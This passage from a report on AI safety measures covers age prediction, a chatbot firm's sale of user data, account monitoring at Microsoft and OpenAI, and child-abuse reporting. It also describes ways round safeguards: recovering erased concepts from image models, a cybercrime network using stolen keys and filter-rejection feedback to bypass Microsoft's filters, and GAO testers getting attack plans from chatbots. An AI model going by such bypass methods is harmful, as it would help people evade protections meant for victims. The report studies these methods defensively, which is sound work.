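KGI concludes that no single signal of age is sufficient. Combining signals should help, as long as they don't all fail on the same people. If a teenager uses a parent's account, for example, how long the account has existed, its stated age and its activity history could all wrongly suggest an adult.

### ChatGPT's postponed adult mode

OpenAI had another reason to estimate age. In October 2025, Sam Altman proposed letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica because the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults." OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would keep children out by giving the under-18 version to anyone whose age it could not confidently confirm, and that adults would have ways to prove their age.

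OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January 2026. They expected minors to gain access, an objection that better age checks would have answered, but they also worried that erotic conversations could make adults emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One adviser, with earlier deaths of ChatGPT users in mind, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

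The plan would also have given adults erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This would have limited the damage from a wrong age estimate, because a teenager mistaken for an adult could have read a sexual story but not made a nude picture of a classmate or had a sexual conversation aloud.

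OpenAI first planned to launch the mode at the start of 2026, then postponed it repeatedly. In September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The delay seems sensible. Failing to identify 12% of minors is a modest problem when the adult version differs only slightly from the teenage one, but a much worse one if the adult version offers erotica. Erotica would also give teenagers a reason to try to look older, so the error rate might rise. OpenAI can avoid both problems by withholding the feature from everyone, though adults who wanted it lose something they can find elsewhere.

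### The privacy cost

Behavioural age prediction affects all users, because the company has to study adults' activity to work out who is a child. Document checks affect fewer people but collect more sensitive information. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country.

Persona deletes Character.AI users' identity documents after a week, and Character.AI never receives them, according to PiunikaWeb. Persona says it develops its age estimation models on separate data, not on its customers' traffic. These precautions depend on Persona keeping its promises. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

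In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and put itself up for sale. The assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, along with IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

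The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell the data and that the proposed terms did not restrict what a buyer could do with it. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder.

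Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, Character.AI said that the buyer would not receive any accounts of under-18 users or data associated with them. It described the deal as a sale of a working platform, not of data. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

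The concession is valuable, but it depends on the same age classification as the chat ban. If a 15-year-old is registered as an adult, their chats would presumably be transferred with those of adults. The chats of someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 might be transferred too. The attorneys general had asked for protection of chats that people wrote as minors, which would cover the second case.

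A company that keeps conversations and risk scores can use them to protect its users, but it can't guarantee who will own that data later. Deleting old chats would have protected teenagers from the sale, even those who had hidden their age well.

### Removing an ability from the model

Google and Character.AI changed who could use an ability but left the ability in the model. This can be enough for a product that runs on the company's own servers, because users can reach the model only through the product. It is much weaker for a model that people can download, because they can delete any filter that comes with it. The only restriction they can't simply switch off is one inside the model itself.

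A developer can try to prevent a model from learning an ability by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers removed text related to biological threats, trained the models from scratch, and then simulated an attack by training the finished models further on the kind of text they had removed.

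The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (pieces of words). Safeguards added after the original training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But when they put the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it. A filtered model with web search might therefore recover much of what its developers filtered out.

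The experiment used text, and pictures may be harder to filter. A model can't easily guess the specific facts that make up a laboratory procedure, but an image model may be able to combine permitted pictures into a forbidden one. A developer might therefore have to leave all nudity or all pictures of children out of the training data, not just illegal pictures of children.

Erasing a concept from a finished model takes less work than training a new one. A typical method changes the model until a prompt containing the unwanted word produces something else. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven such methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

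The researchers took example pictures of an erased concept and searched for an artificial "word" (a string of numbers in the form the model uses for words) that would make the model draw similar pictures. They did not change the model, so it must still have had any ability they recovered. The erased concepts came back with all seven erasure methods. The erasure had mostly cut the connection between the ordinary word and the picture, much as the refusal training in *Modal Aphasia* had attached to the word "feet".

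This attack needs access to the model's internals, which users of Gemini or ChatGPT don't have, so erasure could still be useful in those chatbots as an extra layer behind the filters. For a downloadable model, erasure offers little protection against someone with technical skill, and the evidence for filtering is much better, though it comes from a different kind of model.

### Whether users move elsewhere

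The usual objection to these restrictions is that people will find another tool, and many are available for making undressing pictures. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people. Together they had more than 700 million downloads. Some were general image or face-swapping apps, so most of those downloads probably had other purposes, but anyone refused by Grok could have found a substitute in minutes. Apple and Google removed some of the apps after the group contacted them.

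Downloadable models are harder to withdraw because no company controls the copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for imitating particular people, almost all of them women. People had downloaded these add-ons almost 15 million times since late 2022. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. An add-on can also teach an image model something its developer filtered out of the training data, which makes that filtering less effective.

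Teenagers who lost Character.AI had alternatives too. In October 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, questioned four providers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI, and found that none had robust age checks. Afterwards Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai began to require a subscription for chats with its companions, and Nomi promised further age checks. Teenagers in Australia now have fewer alternatives because the regulator put pressure on several companies at once. If Character.AI had acted alone, its younger users could have moved to its rivals.

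The reply is that extra effort puts off casual users, even if it doesn't stop determined ones. The Grok scandal is indirect evidence for this. Undressing sites existed long before December 2025, but at the height of the trend the Grok account produced many times as many pictures as the average leading site. Presumably many of Grok's users had never bothered with a specialised site and joined in once they only had to reply to a post. The public trend also encouraged them, so convenience may explain only part of the difference.

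Nobody appears to have measured what those users did after X restricted the Grok account. A good study would count the images on rival sites before and after 9 January and compare any rise with the fall on X.

The closest measurement comes from online pornography. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied American states that required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a major site that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. These percentages have different starting points, so they don't cancel out, and Lang and colleagues thought overall use had probably fallen. The search data doesn't show anyone's age, so the fall could consist largely of adults who didn't want to show identification.

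Many people evidently move to other services, and some probably give up. Restricting undressing tools is worthwhile even if only some users give up, because each one who does may spare someone from a fake nude. The benefit is less clear for companion chatbots, because a lonely teenager who leaves Character.AI for an app with weaker safeguards could end up worse off.

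## Account monitoring at Microsoft and OpenAI

People can look for another service if they lose a feature, or reword a request if a filter blocks it. Companies monitor accounts to find people who keep trying, but they usually act after the service has produced something. Microsoft sued a network that had already used the company's AI service to make thousands of prohibited images. OpenAI banned a user for violating its rules eight months before she killed eight people.

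### From an automated flag to a ban

Microsoft and OpenAI both start by monitoring use with software, because there is too much content for people to read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Users can also report content.

Microsoft described its own process to a court in Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025). It applies to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and has four steps:

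1. Classifiers look for harmful text and images in prompts and results, and rate their severity.
2. Other software examines each customer's pattern of use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is.
3. Authorised employees may read the flagged material and confirm or correct the software's judgement.
4. If they confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can cost the customer access.

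Monitoring differs from filtering mainly in the second step. After a filter blocks a forbidden request, a monitor adds it to a count. A business with three blocked requests in 10,000 probably has a few careless users, but one with 3,000 in 10,000 has a serious problem.

OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal it.

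According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI usually issues a warning or blocks the reply, and may also stop the user from sharing the chat. It bans accounts only in a "very limited set of circumstances".

When a business builds an app on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may not see which user sent a request, only which business. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, for developers who want to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of their apps, therefore recommends sending a "safety identifier" with each request. This is a fixed code for each user, made by scrambling an email address or username. It lets OpenAI trace misuse to one person without learning who that is, and makes OpenAI less likely to end a business's access because of one user's behaviour.

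### A thousand false flags for each true one

Planned violence is so rare that even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless conversations. Suppose that one conversation in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they are generous to the classifier. A billion conversations would then produce:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
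|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |

False flags outnumber true ones by about 1,050 to 1. Spending five minutes on each flag would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 40 people. A service with a billion conversations a week would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

Catching more of the dangerous conversations barely changes this ratio. Even if the system caught all of them, there would still be 1,000 false flags for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would lower the ratio to about 105 to 1, but a company that does this by requiring stronger evidence will also miss more real threats.

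A second automated check can help more. Suppose a slower model reads the whole conversation around each flag and keeps 95% of the true flags but only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 900 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, or 11 false flags for each true one, which human reviewers could manage. The benefit will be smaller if both models wrongly flag the same things, such as a chapter of a crime novel.

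Many of the "harmless" conversations will also break some lesser rule, so less of the reviewers' time is wasted than the table suggests. A user can deserve a warning for abusive messages without being a danger to anyone. But this makes the last decision, whether to tell the police, harder, because they need to hear about only a tiny part of what the reviewers see.

### Stolen keys at Microsoft

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited content. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to prove it has permission. Microsoft investigated and concluded that thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

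Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how the thieves had obtained all the keys. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. Programmers sometimes publish code without removing the key, and criminals run programs that search for these exposed keys.

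Some people in the network built the tools, others supplied them, and others used them to make pictures. The tools included a simple image-making app and a relay server that attached a stolen key to each request before passing it to Microsoft, so users needed little skill and no account.

Microsoft's filters still ran, but the app reported when they rejected a prompt and tried to stop Microsoft from rewriting prompts to make them safer. According to Microsoft, this helped the network work out how to get past the filters. Microsoft alleges that four users made sexual or otherwise degrading images of celebrities without their consent. Three others had access but did not appear to have made anything that broke the company's rules.

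By the time of the amended complaint in February 2025, Microsoft put the total at "thousands of harmful images". Microsoft did not say when the misuse began or how many of the images came before July 2024, so the total doesn't show how quickly it noticed. The total is small compared with the Grok scandal, but the women pictured were still harmed.

The thieves exploited a weakness in account monitoring by using accounts that belonged to their victims. An email about abuse could alert the real customer, who could then cancel the key. But suspending the customer would punish the victim, and the thieves could switch to another key. OpenAI's safety identifiers would not solve this either, because whoever controls the requests can make up the identifiers.

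A change in a customer's behaviour is a better clue. If an accounting firm's key is suddenly used to request pictures of actresses, something is probably wrong. Microsoft's pattern software could detect such a change, but it is unclear from the complaint whether the software, a filter or a suspicious customer led to the discovery in July.

Microsoft lets approved businesses with sensitive data turn off monitoring. It then stores none of their prompts or results, which it otherwise keeps for up to 30 days. A key stolen from one of these businesses would be particularly useful to a criminal, but Microsoft does not mention whether the network had any such keys.

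Microsoft filed the case in a federal court in Virginia before the end of 2024. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*, the court issued a restraining order and an injunction that let the company seize a website central to the operation, and a public copy of the network's code also went offline. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois, at least for now, to avoid complicating any criminal case.

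Unlike a ban, a lawsuit can reach the people behind many accounts. Losing access to Microsoft's services would not have stopped these defendants, because some of their relay servers also worked with other companies' AI services, including Google's. But Microsoft's staff and lawyers spent months on the case, and most of the people the company identified live outside the United States. That much effort makes sense against the suppliers of a tool, but not against each person who used it.

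### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then decided that it broke the rules (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers also considered whether to tell the police, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

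CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered going to the police. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* mentions "troubling descriptions of violent scenarios" in the messages, which is too vague for outsiders to judge whether the decision not to contact police earlier was reasonable.

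There may have been no imminent threat in June, since the attack came eight months later. Requiring an imminent threat spares many harmless people a visit from the police, but it works badly if the company applies the test only once, because someone who is months away from violence when a reviewer reads their messages can be much closer to it later.

OpenAI had another chance to look, because the attacker had a second ChatGPT account. The company has a system for detecting banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the police released her name. It then gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when the attacker opened the account or what she used it for. If a name was enough to find the account in February, OpenAI may have had information that could have linked the two accounts earlier, although a name alone is weak evidence when many people share it.

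A ban can therefore make a dangerous person harder to monitor. It removes their access to the chatbot, but it also ends the conversation that alerted the company, and if they return unnoticed, their new account isn't linked to their earlier record.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February promised several changes:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for going to the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases.
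- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous.
- It would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to support in their own area.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. But she wrote that the company had begun refining those criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the work came before the shooting. OpenAI could have used the looser criteria to look again at people it had recently banned for violence, but her letter does not mention any such review. It would have been much less work than searching all of ChatGPT again, because people had already read those cases.

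Canada first responded with political pressure. Ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The ministers proposed the direct police contacts, and Canadian leaders also called for new protocols on threats that AI companies discover. The AI minister's office said it would review O'Leary's letter. The changes at that point were promises from OpenAI and created no legal duty for its competitors.

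The courts may create one. The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and that survivors filed another 30 around the start of September. The survivors argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account.

It is harder to say what such a duty would require in all the other cases. Suppose OpenAI bans 5,000 people a year for violent messages, and one of them will go on to kill. If it reported all of them, the police would still have to work out which one to worry about. If it reported nobody until an attack was imminent, it might not report the killer in time. A sensible middle course would be to report the most worrying people earlier and check on the others again after a few weeks, including whether they have opened new accounts.

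The Tumbler Ridge case concerns text, but OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live's voice conversations. If reviewers can hear the recording, a laugh or a flat tone may help them tell a joke from a threat.

### Whether monitoring stopped the GAO's testers

OpenAI had months to act in the Tumbler Ridge case, but four companies had only a few hours in a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four products' safeguards responded, but the testers got around them with common techniques. In less than 12 hours, each product had supplied information that GAO judged usable for an attack.

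Account monitoring did not interrupt any of GAO's tests in time. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one company locked the testers' account, but only after its chatbot had provided the information. Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) adds that two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, though Raw Story mentions only one company doing so. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error. It did not reveal which company took which action, and it tested each product only once, so the results can't be used to rank them.

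According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. Kevin Walsh of GAO gave a similar breakdown from a company he did not name. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), he recalled its representatives saying that about a third of more than 300 prompts had led to refusals.

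If so, one account received about 100 refusals in half a day. Each refusal was a success for the filter or the model's training, but for monitoring it should also have counted as a warning about the same person, since most users probably don't receive that many in a year. The company's software may well have flagged the account and put it in a queue, but a queue that takes a day would be too slow for a 12-hour test.

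A company could automatically pause an account after a certain number of serious refusals and then have a person review it. OpenAI already does something similar in voice chats, where monitors can end a call about biological weapons. Some novelists and security researchers would lose access for a day. This seems acceptable when the refusals concern mass-casualty attacks, since ordinary users should rarely trigger them, but not for milder subjects, where chatbots often refuse harmless questions.

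Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower risk and moderates differently. But an attacker can also buy a subscription, and GAO's testers had paid for three of the four products only to get higher usage limits. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

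The companies can usually choose whom to report, but the main exception is suspected child sexual abuse material. American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews the reports and passes them to the police. The material is itself illegal, so a reviewer does not have to predict what the user will do next.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has the latest half-year figures, and TechStory has the earlier ones:

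| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports from OpenAI grew 134-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but the amount of content in them grew only 39-fold. The average fell from more than three pieces of content per report to about one, so the number of reports exaggerates the increase. Over the last year, reports and content both rose by 69%.

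Neither figure is a count of offenders. OpenAI said in its report for early 2025 that it may send several reports about one user or one piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The figures also don't measure how much abuse material ChatGPT has produced, because OpenAI reports material that users upload as well. An increase probably comes from some mix of more abuse, more users and better detection.

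Hash matching can recognise copies of the many abuse images that investigators have already identified, with very few mistakes. A newly made image has no match, so a classifier has to judge it. Classifiers matter more as people use AI to make such images, although NCMEC has begun to offer a list of known AI-generated ones, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

As of October 2025, OpenAI was using a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety group, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain (*Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025). OpenAI has since produced its own CSAM Image Classifier, and the model card for it is among the latest additions to the company's index of safety documents.

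For a classifier like this, the false-alarm rate matters as much as recall, the measure OpenAI reports for its other image filters. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a million of the 4 billion images that ChatGPT's users create each week, it would produce 4,000 false flags a week, not counting uploads. The average rate can also be misleading, because most pictures contain no children and the mistakes will cluster among innocent pictures that do, such as a photo of a toddler in the bath or of a child's rash that a parent wants to ask about.

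A false report could lead to a police investigation of a parent, so a person should look at the picture first. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes review by human experts, but only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This review protects parents from some of the software's mistakes, but it also means that a stranger sees the photograph.

### The privacy objection

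In 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide blamed ChatGPT. OpenAI later disclosed that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to intend to harm others and could refer them to the police. The German technology site heise online asked in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* whether this meant the company scanned every chat. Futurism reported that many users were angry. Some pointed out that Sam Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

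One of the critics, the public defender Stephen Hardwick, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and so could easily trigger a classifier. Their clients rely on them to keep this work confidential. A doctor who describes an injury or a victim who describes an assault could also trigger it. If these people expect a stranger to read their words, they may stop asking for help.

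The objection is stronger for voice recordings and photographs. A reviewer can read a typed message without learning who wrote it, but a recording contains the speaker's voice and perhaps that of a child or colleague in the background. A photograph may show faces, a home or a medical problem. Other people in these recordings and photographs may never have used ChatGPT or agreed to its privacy policy.

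The companies reply that people see very little of what the software scans. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information, keeps the work within secure systems and requires confidentiality. Microsoft's reviewers can open only flagged material, and only with a manager's approval each time. For services Microsoft hosts in the European Economic Area, its reviewers work there too.

These limits reduce the risk of gossip and leaks, but they don't reduce the number of harmless conversations flagged by mistake. In the invented example, reviewers would open about 1,050 harmless conversations to find one dangerous one. A more accurate classifier would therefore also protect privacy, as would a second automated check before a person looks. Neither would satisfy someone who objects to any scanning, but hardly any monitoring would be possible without it, and the victims of an attack or of a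 fake nude also have a claim to protection.

Altman's comparison with therapists doesn't settle the question either. In many places a therapist may, or must, break confidentiality if a patient seriously threatens someone. But a therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI's reviewers have only some messages and perhaps a recording. The reviewers have more reason to be unsure, which supports a high threshold for calling the police, though perhaps not as high as the one OpenAI used in June 2025.

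Businesses can get more privacy than individuals. Microsoft's opt-out is for customers whose data is too sensitive to share, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement. A person who talks to ChatGPT about their health has no equivalent option, since OpenAI may keep even temporary chats for a while. Governments can also request data that OpenAI stores. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI counted 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests.

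Users could judge the trade-off better if OpenAI published how many conversations its reviewers open, how many turn out to be harmless and how many go to the police. O'Leary promised Canada more transparency about police referrals. The number of harmless conversations opened would be the most useful figure for ordinary users who want to estimate the chance that a stranger will listen to their voice or look at their photographs.
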